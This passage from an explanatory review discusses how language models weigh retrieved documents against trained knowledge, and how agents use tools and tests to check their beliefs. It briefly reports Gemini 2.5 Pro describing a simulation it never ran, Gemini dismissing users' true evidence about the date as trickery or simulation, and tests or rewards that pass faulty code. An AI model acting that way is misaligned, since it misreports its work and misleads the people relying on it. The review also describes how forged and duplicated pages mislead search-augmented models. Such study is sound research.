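The figures in the first column may not show what the models came to believe, though they are alarming if they do. A person who reads "The director of this film is X. Who directed this film?" may take it as a reading exercise and answer X without believing that X directed the film. The large effect of the instructions supports this interpretation, since the same models, shown the same sentence, could mostly give their own answer when told to.

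The drop from the first column to the second is harder to justify. A model's own earlier answer contains no new information about the film, so a careful reader would give the same reply in both situations. The drop also depends on the earlier answer appearing in the conversation as the model's own turn. When the user instead wrote "You said" followed by that answer, GPT-5.5 still gave the false one 98.2% of the time.

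Once the models had given an answer, they sensibly accepted false sentences less often about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence for 71.0% of the well-known subjects and 94.6% of the obscure ones. It had answered only 62% of all the questions correctly without documents, so many of its trained answers deserved little confidence. When the models saw the document without having answered first, how well known the subject was made almost no difference to any of them except Llama.

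### The GPT-5.2 figures

Jeripity Venkata also cites a much worse result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the experiment by Sun and colleagues. They told the model to answer a multiple-choice question from its own knowledge and gave it a passage as a distraction. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its earlier answer and 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for another. When the passage was absurd, such as one that attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party, its accuracy was 71.8%.

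"Accuracy" in this test means agreement with the model's own earlier answer, so GPT-5.2's score of 33.7% shows that it often failed to set a passage aside when told to. The answers that didn't match were not necessarily false, because Sun and colleagues took their questions from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable. GPT-5.5 did far better under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, and a one-sentence document is less persuasive than a real passage.

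When GPT-5.2 was instead told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its trained answers. So its trained answers affected its replies when they should not have, just as the passages did under the other instruction.

### Size, wording, language and changing facts

In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, larger models generally kept their trained answers more often, partly because small models often had no answer to keep. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. On average, it made the Qwen3 models 13 points less likely to give the memorised answer, while the standard assistant versions of Ministral-3 became 21 points more likely to give it.

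The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. Replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3 14B. The new wording contains no evidence about any capital, so one prompt is a poor basis for judging how a model weighs evidence in general.

A document's language also affects how much it influences a model's answer. Zhao and colleagues gave models a question in one language and a passage in another. On questions that required reasoning, passages in languages with plenty of training data had more influence. On questions about people, places and works, a shared alphabet mattered more. Passages in Swahili or Icelandic could correct a model's mistakes better than passages in Chinese or Japanese, probably because the Latin alphabet made the names easier to match. Neither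 the alphabet nor the amount of training data shows whether a passage's author is reliable.

Augenstein reports results from DynamicQA, a set of questions about fixed, changing and disputed facts. Documents changed models' answers most easily for facts that never change and least easily for facts that change often, which is the opposite of what is needed in the prime minister example. Jeripity Venkata looked for a related pattern by counting how often people had edited each subject's entry in the database Wikidata, and found none. But most of those questions were about fixed facts, so they were a poor test for the pattern.

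Augenstein also warns that artificial documents make models look more resistant than they are. In DRUID, a collection of real web pages gathered for checking claims, models rejected the context less often than in artificial tests. They relied most on pages from fact-checking sites, probably because those pages are direct and assertive.

### Accepting false documents

Search results often mix true and false pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions whose answers can change. In live searches, the most common failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was to find the right page but give a wrong answer because of other pages.

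They then built fixed sets of documents to see which kinds of page caused the problem. Some pages were out of date, and others answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. They also put new dates on old pages and made copies of correct pages with false names. The results below are for GPT-5.4 mini.

| Documents in the context | Accuracy |
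|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% |
| Correct and outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Also pages on slightly different questions | 55.6% |
| Also redated and forged pages, with web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The false pages had suspicious addresses such as totally-real-news.info, which helps explain why hiding the addresses lowered accuracy. When Hu and colleagues swapped the addresses of true and false pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping dates on true and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

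Hu and colleagues' criticism that the models judge documents by surface signals instead of content is only partly fair. The figure of 90 in the earlier example describes a source, and a reader could not estimate it without considering where the claim came from. A web address is also hard to fake, because the search software can identify the site it fetched a page from. A date printed on a page deserves less trust, since whoever runs the site can change it.

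Asking GPT-5.4 mini to assess each document before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when the documents' addresses were shown, and from 34.0% to 43.1% when they were hidden. So the model could judge the evidence better than it did by default. The same step made a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, much less accurate. Some questions may have had no identifiable answer once the forged pages were added, although two people who checked 30 of the questions found none with this problem.

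Copies of a document can also mislead a model. Sun and colleagues repeated the same passage several times in the context, and models became more likely to follow it when asked to answer from the passage. When the models had to report both sides of a disagreement, their remaining mistakes favoured the answer that appeared more often. Publishing the same false claim on several sites can therefore help someone mislead a search system, unless the software removes duplicates.

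### Refusing to believe the date

The opposite mistake became widely known in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on the 18th (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). The model's training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet access. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date. Once it could search the web, the model accepted that the year was 2025 and apologised.

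Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Karpathy supplied all of his evidence himself, so his second and third proofs added little to the first, while the search results came from elsewhere. The model's mistake was to start by treating a new year as too unlikely. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people then use them for a year or more. A model in use should therefore expect the date to be later than anything in its training data and need very little evidence to accept that a new year has begun.

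A model can still doubt that the present is real after searching. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post with examples from February 2026, describes the reasoning Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote before answering. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the search results had dates from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. Gemini called this "alternate reality or satire" in its reasoning, but correctly named Pete Hegseth in its answer. For another question, it described the results as "almost certainly simulated". The blogger found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, although much of its reasoning treated the present as a hypothetical scenario.

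Other users have reported similar behaviour. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, the model said a correct date was probably due to a fault in the user's system clock. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model treating a factual newsletter about 2025 as fiction in its reasoning. These are individual reports about one family of models, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

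If a model treats its search results as possibly simulated, more results are unlikely to change that, because ten websites that agree count as one source if one person invented them all. There is some reason to consider this possibility, since developers do test models with invented scenarios. But surprising news is poor evidence of a simulation, because real news from after the training cutoff will also be surprising given what the model learned.

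Gemini did update its belief about the Department of War in the working sense, even though it called the evidence fictional in its reasoning. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in smaller open models. They asked each model for the current year and checked which verb it preferred after phrases such as "In 2023 there". The verb shows whether the model treats 2023 as past ("was") or as present or future ("is" or "will").

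In newly pretrained models, the year implied by the verbs was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the year the model gave in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. A date in the system prompt can therefore correct what a model says about the date without changing everything that depends on it. This may help explain Gemini's behaviour, although van Adrichem and colleagues did not test Gemini.

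Models can also reject true reports that have nothing to do with the date. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a language model that labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake because a worker's injury seemed "highly improbable". In other cases, a system treated a failed search as proof that somebody had invented the story. This worked for a video about an asteroid hitting the moon, which newspapers everywhere would have reported, but a search would probably find nothing about a real local accident in a place with little English-language news.

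### Old answers that survive a search

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied outdated answers more systematically, using 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company officers and warnings on drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, and several open models. With OpenAI's search service, Luna's accuracy at judging whether a statement was still true rose from 55.7% to 97.5%, which it could not have reached if it routinely disbelieved search results.

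Many of the remaining errors came from reading too little. When Luna had to judge whether Alex Chriss was still the head of PayPal, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. In tests where every model received the same search results, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened.

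Models that rarely open pages may also be weaker in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that reading helps. Walters and colleagues therefore put the correct Wikipedia page directly into the prompt for 50 claims about athletes' clubs. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt. The small Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

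The search results for athletes were themselves contradictory, with short extracts showing the new club for 72% of the athletes and the old one for 70%. When a model sees both clubs, what it learned in training can determine which one it picks. Opening the page would usually settle the question. Repeating the original question after each page also corrected 41 of 157 failures in a task where models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts.

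### Inside the model

A model sometimes gives the answer it memorised in training even when the right page is in the prompt. To find out why, researchers use the logit lens, which converts the activations from a middle layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The scores show roughly which answer is ahead at that layer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the memorised answer and the one from the context separate clearly only in the second half of the network.

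Walters and colleagues tracked the scores of athletes' old and new clubs through the layers of three open models. When a model wrongly answered with the old club, the page had still raised the new club's score, but it had lowered the old club's score much less than in the successful cases. In Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club led for a while before the old one overtook it in the final layers. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club took the lead first and kept it. The information from the page had therefore reached the later layers of all three models, but the old club still scored higher. The prompts also contained a list of facts that named the old club, so the old club had support from the context as well as from the weights. Walters and colleagues did not change any activations to see whether the answer would change, so their measurements describe the failure but do not establish its cause.

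Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that carry each answer. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, identified some heads that mainly pass on memorised facts and others that mainly pass on information from the context. This suggested that developers could make a model rely more on retrieved documents by switching off the memory heads.

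Later work made that look less promising. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that "memory heads" and "context heads" can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of changing several heads do not simply add up. Switching off a head that favours the old prime minister in one prompt might therefore remove support for the new one in another.

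## Tools that let a model test a belief

When a retrieved page contradicts what a model learned in training, another page may not settle which is right. But a model can test some beliefs more directly. To test a suspected bug in a program, for example, it can change the code, predict the output, and run the program to check the prediction.

### Reasoning, acting and observing

Most agents work in a loop that became widely known in 2022. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a language model wrote a thought and then an action, such as a search. Software carried out the action and added the result, called an observation, to the context, and the model then wrote its next thought.

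In ReAct's notation, an ordinary agent chooses from a set A of actions that its environment offers. ReAct expands this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. A choice from L, called a thought, changes the context and so may change what the model does next. But a thought has no effect on the environment and no observation follows it, so only an action from A can bring back something the model did not write.

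The main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. The weights stayed frozen, and the model learned the format from a few examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning without actions. On FEVER, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone.

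Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts and found that invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without actions, and none of the failures with ReAct. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of ReAct's failures, and reasoning errors caused 47%, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The best results came from switching methods when the first gave no answer or no confident one.

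*ReAct* attributes much of its success to alternating thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. In text games about household tasks, its experiments traced the success to prompt examples that closely resembled the task, and small changes such as using synonyms could undo it. This is a serious objection to the prompting method, but an observation still brings in outside information even if the thoughts around it contribute little.

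However, the software has to write the observation, because a model can produce text that looks like a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when it reported a simulation it had never run. Kulveit and colleagues note that a language model receives its own output back as input with nothing to distinguish it from other input, and they suggest marking the difference. Agent software does this by placing tool results in a separate, labelled part of the context.

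### A bug and a failed prediction

Suppose a library charges 50 pence for each day a book is overdue. One test of its software uses a book due on 28 February 2028 and returned on 1 March. Because 2028 is a leap year, the book is two days late and the fee should be £1.00, but the program returns £0.50.

A programming agent reads the function that counts the days and suspects that its long, hand-written calculation leaves out 29 February. That would make the book one day late and explain the 50 pence. The agent replaces the calculation with a standard date function, predicts that the test will now pass, and runs it, but the program still returns £0.50.

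The agent prints the day count, which is 2, so the count is not the problem. It opens the function that turns days into a fee and finds that the function subtracts one day before multiplying, perhaps because the library once had a one-day grace period. The agent removes the subtraction and predicts a fee of £1.00, which the code then returns. It also tries the same dates in 2027, when the book would be one day late, and gets 50 pence as expected.

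Both diagnoses explained the first £0.50 equally well. Changing the day count distinguished between them, because the first diagnosis predicted £1.00 after the change and the second predicted £0.50.

Some invented probabilities show how much the failure should matter. Say the agent gave its first diagnosis a probability of 70%. If the diagnosis was right, the test had a 95% chance of passing after the change, since the agent might have botched the repair. If it was wrong, the chance was 2%. The failure then lowers the diagnosis to

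(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.11

A pass would have raised it to 99%. The two figures average 70% when weighted by how likely each result was, as they must under the martingale property.

### What more thinking cannot add

Information theory gives a general limit on what a model can find out without tools. Let W be some fact about the world that the model is unsure of. The model's answer A depends on its weights θ, the prompt x, and the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, which have nothing to do with W. It follows that

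I(W; A) ≤ I(W; θ, x)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is a case of the data-processing inequality. It holds because once θ and x are known, the answer A reveals nothing more about W, so θ, x and A together contain as much information about W as θ and x do. A alone cannot contain more than all three together.

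Any reasoning the model writes before it answers also comes from the weights, the prompt and the random numbers, so making it longer does not raise the limit. If somebody flips a fair coin in another room, a model that reasons about it for a million tokens will still be right half the time. A camera that reports the coin correctly 90% of the time would supply about 0.53 of the one missing bit.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the inequality to set an upper limit on any model's reliability. If the right answer depends on circumstances the prompt leaves out, no model can recover them from the prompt. *Information mechanics* (2026) derives the same limit for any system that the outside world affects only through observations, which would include a person in a closed room.

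Without tools, a model is limited to what its weights and prompt contain, but its first answer may use only a small part of that. A second answer can be better because the model draws on the weights and prompt again, as well as on its first attempt. Thinking can therefore draw out consequences and catch mistakes.

For mathematics, the inequality sets no useful limit. Whether a number is prime follows from the number itself, so in Shannon's theory there is no uncertainty to remove, even for someone who doesn't know the answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which became better than any human at board games by playing against itself, using only the rules. Standard information theory implies that it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power, and show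 that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power.

The library bug falls between the coin and the prime number. The agent had the code of both functions, so a perfect reader could have worked out the second £0.50 without running anything. The run corrected a mistake in the agent's reading. If the fault had been in a setting on the library's server, reading the code could not have revealed it, and the run would have given the agent a new fact.

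### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

This suggests that asking a model to review its own answer should help when the prompt contains the information the review needs, but should do little to supply missing facts. In 2023, several papers reported large gains from such reviews. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. The experimenters had stopped the process as soon as the model was right, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, even random second guesses would raise the score on multiple-choice questions.

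Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | After two reviews, no help | With reviews stopped at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
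| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When asked to review its answers to mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept them, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The wording of the request is part of the reason, because asking a model to find problems implies that there are some. Llama 2 scored 62% in mathematics before any review and between 43.5% and 58% after one, depending on the wording.

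Huang and colleagues also compared debate with majority voting at a similar level of computing effort. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, scored 83.0% on the mathematics questions. A majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

Outside feedback can help a model correct its answers. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, writes a critique based on the result, and revises, for up to three rounds on factual questions. With Google search as the tool, ChatGPT's average score on three sets of factual questions, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose by 7.7 points. When the models had to write the evidence themselves, ChatGPT's score rose by only 2.3 points, and the score of an older model, text-davinci-003, did not improve.

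Gou and colleagues also had the models answer mathematics questions by writing programs, and here the tool mattered less. ChatGPT's score on school mathematics rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could see the results of running its programs, and to 77.0% when it could not. This fits the data-processing argument, since a mathematics question, unlike one about an obscure person, contains everything needed to answer it. The older model's score rose by 2.1 points with the results but fell by 1.8 points without them, so it still needed the tool.

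### Reasoning models that check themselves

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models often stop to check their work. Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) studied eight of them on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 attempts per model. They used another model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, then examined what happened between one answer and the next.

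More than 90% of these stretches left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The tokens after the first answer made up 17 to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even weaker result for DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

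These counts leave out any mistake that a model notices before it reaches its first answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) partly fills this gap by planting errors in the reasoning. The small model Qwen3-4B openly corrected 42.7% of the errors in a set of school problems and 81.9% in a harder set. Models of the R1 family rarely corrected errors in the school problems openly. In 55 to 78% of cases, they still gave the right final answer while the error remained in the text, so a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its corrections.

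Checking works best when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would make each formula true. Finding such values can be extremely hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. A second attempt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across all five models, it changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

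On a set of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles, by contrast, Haiku corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions require specialist knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one point. Stav and colleagues did not compare their method with a majority vote, as Huang and colleagues had recommended, so some of the gains may come from the extra computing. Even so, the title of the 2023 paper now looks too general, because models can correct themselves without outside help when they can check the answer against the question.

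### How strict a test each tool provides

A test is strict if a false belief is unlikely to pass it. In the library example, the test had a 95% chance of passing if the agent's first diagnosis was right and a 2% chance if it was wrong, a ratio of 47.5. The table lists common tools roughly from strictest to least strict.

| Tool | What it checks | How a false belief can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
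| Running a program | What the program does with certain inputs | The fault affects only other inputs |
| Measurement | A quantity in the world | The instrument is faulty or measures something else |
| Simulation | What follows from a set of assumptions | The assumptions are wrong |
| Search | Whether other accounts agree | The accounts are old, false or copied from each other |
| Another model's opinion | Whether that model agrees | Both models learned the same mistake |

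The strictest tools apply to the fewest beliefs. For example, a proof checker can't establish who the British prime minister is, though a search usually can. How the tools rank also depends on the case, since a good thermometer gives better evidence about a room's temperature than a badly chosen software test gives about a program.

A second model comes last because its mistakes are often the same as the first model's. Suppose it learned from similar text and agrees with a correct answer 90% of the time and with a typical wrong answer 60% of the time. Its agreement would then raise confidence in an answer from 50% to only 60%. If it agreed with wrong answers 10% of the time, confidence would rise to 90%.

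### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it over 11 days in August, using Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the axioms and rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks to a reader.

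*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents, using an early form of its model Claude Fable 5.2. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as in the first run, and produced a proof a seventh as long. They had no internet access and no researcher directing them, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. A grader checked all the work they submitted to the shared project.

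This kind of check lets agents build on each other's work without trusting each other. In the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, one agent's faulty summary could end up in the final report. If an agent in the Fermat project wrote a faulty proof, the checker would reject it before other agents relied on it.

A proof checker is less useful for finding out that a statement is false, because the statement may still be true when the checker rejects a proof of it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the August run with extracts from the agents' reasoning, describes several false intermediate statements. On the last day, an agent approved one of these based on a general argument. Another agent found a counterexample by working through a specific case, before anyone had tried to prove the statement.

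The same evening, an agent rechecked a different statement it had approved, because a colleague objected. Its argument had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side, which is not allowed for that kind of map, and the statement was false as written. The objection was useful here because it pointed to a step the agent could check for itself.

On 17 August, the agents' platform marked the whole theorem as proved. One of the agents warned the team not to say yet that the theorem had been formalised. The platform had checked each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on, so in principle two theorems could have depended on each other. Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single project, which confirmed that the proof had no gaps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently in another programming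 language, also accepted the proof.

### How a test can mislead

Even a perfect checker only checks the statement it receives. If someone had made a small error in typing Fermat's theorem, the agents could have produced a valid proof of something else. At Anthropic, a person wrote the one-line goal, and a separate program confirmed that the proved statement matched a reference version. Readers need to interpret the intermediate results more carefully, because the agents proved theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that the argument required. Seeing "Ribet" marked as proved therefore doesn't mean that the general theorem was checked.

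Software tests usually leave much more unchecked. A fee function that always returned £1.00 would pass the library's test for February 2028.

The model may also have written the test. If an agent believes that 1 March always comes one day after 28 February, it may write a program that charges 50 pence in 2028 and a test that expects 50 pence. The test passes because both contain the same mistake. The expected value should therefore come from an independent source, such as the library's published charges and a calendar. Running a new test on the faulty program before repairing it also helps, because a test that passes both before and after the repair is no evidence that the repair worked.

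Finally, the model has to interpret the result correctly. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, a file failed with errors about an "ambiguous term" because Lean's library uses the name Gamma for two different things. The mathematics was correct, but the agent had to identify the naming conflict before it could fix the file. An agent that treated every error as a refutation would have discarded a good proof. Just after the proof was complete, another agent was briefly confused by its earlier record from the platform, which showed the final step as still open. It queried the platform again before drawing any conclusion.

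### Training on results

PaLM, a 2022 language model, learned to use tools from a few examples in its prompt. Yao and colleagues also trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct attempts that had ended in a correct answer. On HotpotQA, the trained version with 8 billion weights outperformed a version with 62 billion weights using any of the prompting methods.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning. They give a model a task that software can check, such as repairing a program so that it passes hidden tests, and have the model attempt it several times. Each attempt may include reasoning, tool calls and their results. The software scores each attempt, and training makes the model's choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In a common version, each attempt is weighted by its score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass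 and score 1 while the rest score 0, the passing attempts each get a weight of +0.75 and the others each get −0.25.

Nobody has to label the individual steps. An agent that ignores a failed test will seldom finish with a working program, so the training makes that behaviour rarer. *ScRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to self-correction, using rewards to teach a model when and how to revise an answer. The method depends on the quality of the checker. If the hidden tests covered only February 2028, a function that always returned £1.00 would pass them all, and the training would reinforce it.

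Training a model on more examples of checking does not necessarily make it better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that contained more reflection. Accuracy rose about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The models learned by imitating finished solutions and received no rewards for their own attempts, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning.

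Training of this kind answers part of Sutton's objection. He told Patel that without a goal there is no better or worse thing to say, and that an agent should learn by trying things and seeing what works. In reinforcement learning, a model has a goal and takes actions, and training changes its weights according to the consequences. Sutton allowed an exception for mathematical tasks, but the tasks can also involve programs that interact with databases, websites or instruments, whose responses do not follow from the prompt.

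His demand for a model that predicts what will happen is harder to meet. Developers commonly don't train the model to predict the text of tool results, so it learns to respond well to results without necessarily learning to predict them. Training also normally ends at release, so the library's agent can correct its diagnosis and repair the right function without any change to its weights.

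## Whether agents use the tests available to them

The agent that repaired the library's fee program predicted what each run would return, and dropped its first diagnosis when the prediction failed. An agent's software does not usually require this, so the agent could have seen the second £0.50 and kept adjusting the day count. Agents have tests available much more often than they use them.

### Agents in eight laboratories

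*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question, covering more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Four domains mainly required the agent to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of crystal surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, also required searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent had to infer the structure of a compound from its spectra, the layout of a resistor network from measurements between pairs of points, or which metal ions were in a solution.

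In the ion task, the agent can add reagents, heat the sample, measure its acidity or try a flame test, and the software calculates what a chemist would see. The sample is small, so the agent has to choose its experiments well. Silver and lead ions, for example, both form a white solid with chloride, but only the lead compound dissolves in hot water. An agent that suspects silver should therefore heat the sample before it answers.

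Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds, the software that prompts the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. One scaffold was the ReAct loop, and the other had the model request tools in a structured format. The best agents scored close to the maximum on simple procedural tasks. On the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

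To find out how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues sampled traces, the complete records of individual runs, from the ReAct scaffold. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each trace as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. The model also linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted, and quoted the passage that justified each label and link. Software then searched the resulting diagrams for fixed patterns.

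| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence against it | 26% |
| The agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The agents formed a hypothesis from evidence in 65% of traces, but often did not go on to test it. In the three domains where they had to infer something hidden, which is where testing matters most, 63% of traces contained an untested claim.

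### What the percentages measure

Each figure is the share of traces in which a pattern occurred, so the first one means that agents ignored results in 68% of traces, not that they ignored 68% of their results. This pattern was most common in the procedural domains, at 82% of traces, and least common in the three inference domains, at 60%. Ignoring a result is sometimes harmless. For example, an agent that follows a set procedure may have nothing to learn from a message that a file has been converted.

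An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to revise it. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it does not measure how often agents changed their beliefs when a test contradicted them. Only 29% of traces contained any update, which suggests that most updates followed contrary evidence.

It is harder to excuse the agents for leaving claims untested and rarely running repeated tests. When several ions react in similar ways, one observation is rarely enough to identify which one is present.

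Using a language model for the labelling seems to be less of a problem than it sounds. On 25 traces, its labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time, while two humans matched each other 92.6% of the time. The model agreed with humans partly because an expert had adjusted its instructions until the labels fitted the expert's own reading.

A more serious weakness is that the labels cover only what the agents wrote. Models can correct an error without mentioning it, and Sobotka and colleagues found updates in the activations that were closer to Bayes' rule than the stated updates. If an agent uses a result to pick a better experiment but doesn't say so, the result may be labelled as ignored. The true rate of ignored results is therefore probably below 68%, but nobody has measured how far below.

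### Model against scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the models and that better scaffolds alone cannot repair it. To separate the two, they first gave each model questions about the facts and the reasoning needed in each domain. They estimated its abilities with item response theory, a method for scoring examinations, in which the probability of a correct answer is

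P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

They then predicted success on the laboratory tasks from these abilities, the domain, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the prediction explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

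Shares of this kind depend on how much each factor varied in the experiment. If every agent had used the same model, differences between models would have explained nothing. The three models differed widely in ability, but the two scaffolds used the same basic loop and differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. The result shows that this difference hardly matters, but it provides little information about scaffolds that change how an agent handles evidence.

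Ríos-García and colleagues also tested a stronger kind of help. They started the agent's new run with the reasoning, tool calls and results from part of an earlier run already in its context. The earlier run had either succeeded or failed, and the replayed part was either its first one or two steps or nearly all of it.

In the task of training a program to predict materials' properties, giving the agent one or two good steps was enough to raise its success rate. In the tasks on ions, spectra and synthesis routes, success improved only when the agent received almost all of a successful run, by which point most of the work was done. The experiment measured success, so it does not directly show whether a good start changed how the agents treated later evidence.

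### A newer model with the same habit

All three models are now well behind the best available. The closest to a replication on a newer model is an experiment with GPT-5.5 in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026). The agents studied a program that estimates the energy of arrangements of atoms. They had to find which crystal structure has the lowest estimated energy for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern.

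Across three runs of an agent that makes a plan, carries it out and then plans again, 83% of the classified steps were tests and none were belief updates. The agent ran many computations, but it never wrote down how likely a hypothesis was and then revised that estimate after seeing a result.

Finding zero explicit revisions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the planning agent had no tool for recording beliefs and GPT-5.5 may have updated without writing anything down. Takahara and Mizoguchi claim only that explicit revision did not arise from planning alone, and they think a suitable prompt might have produced it.

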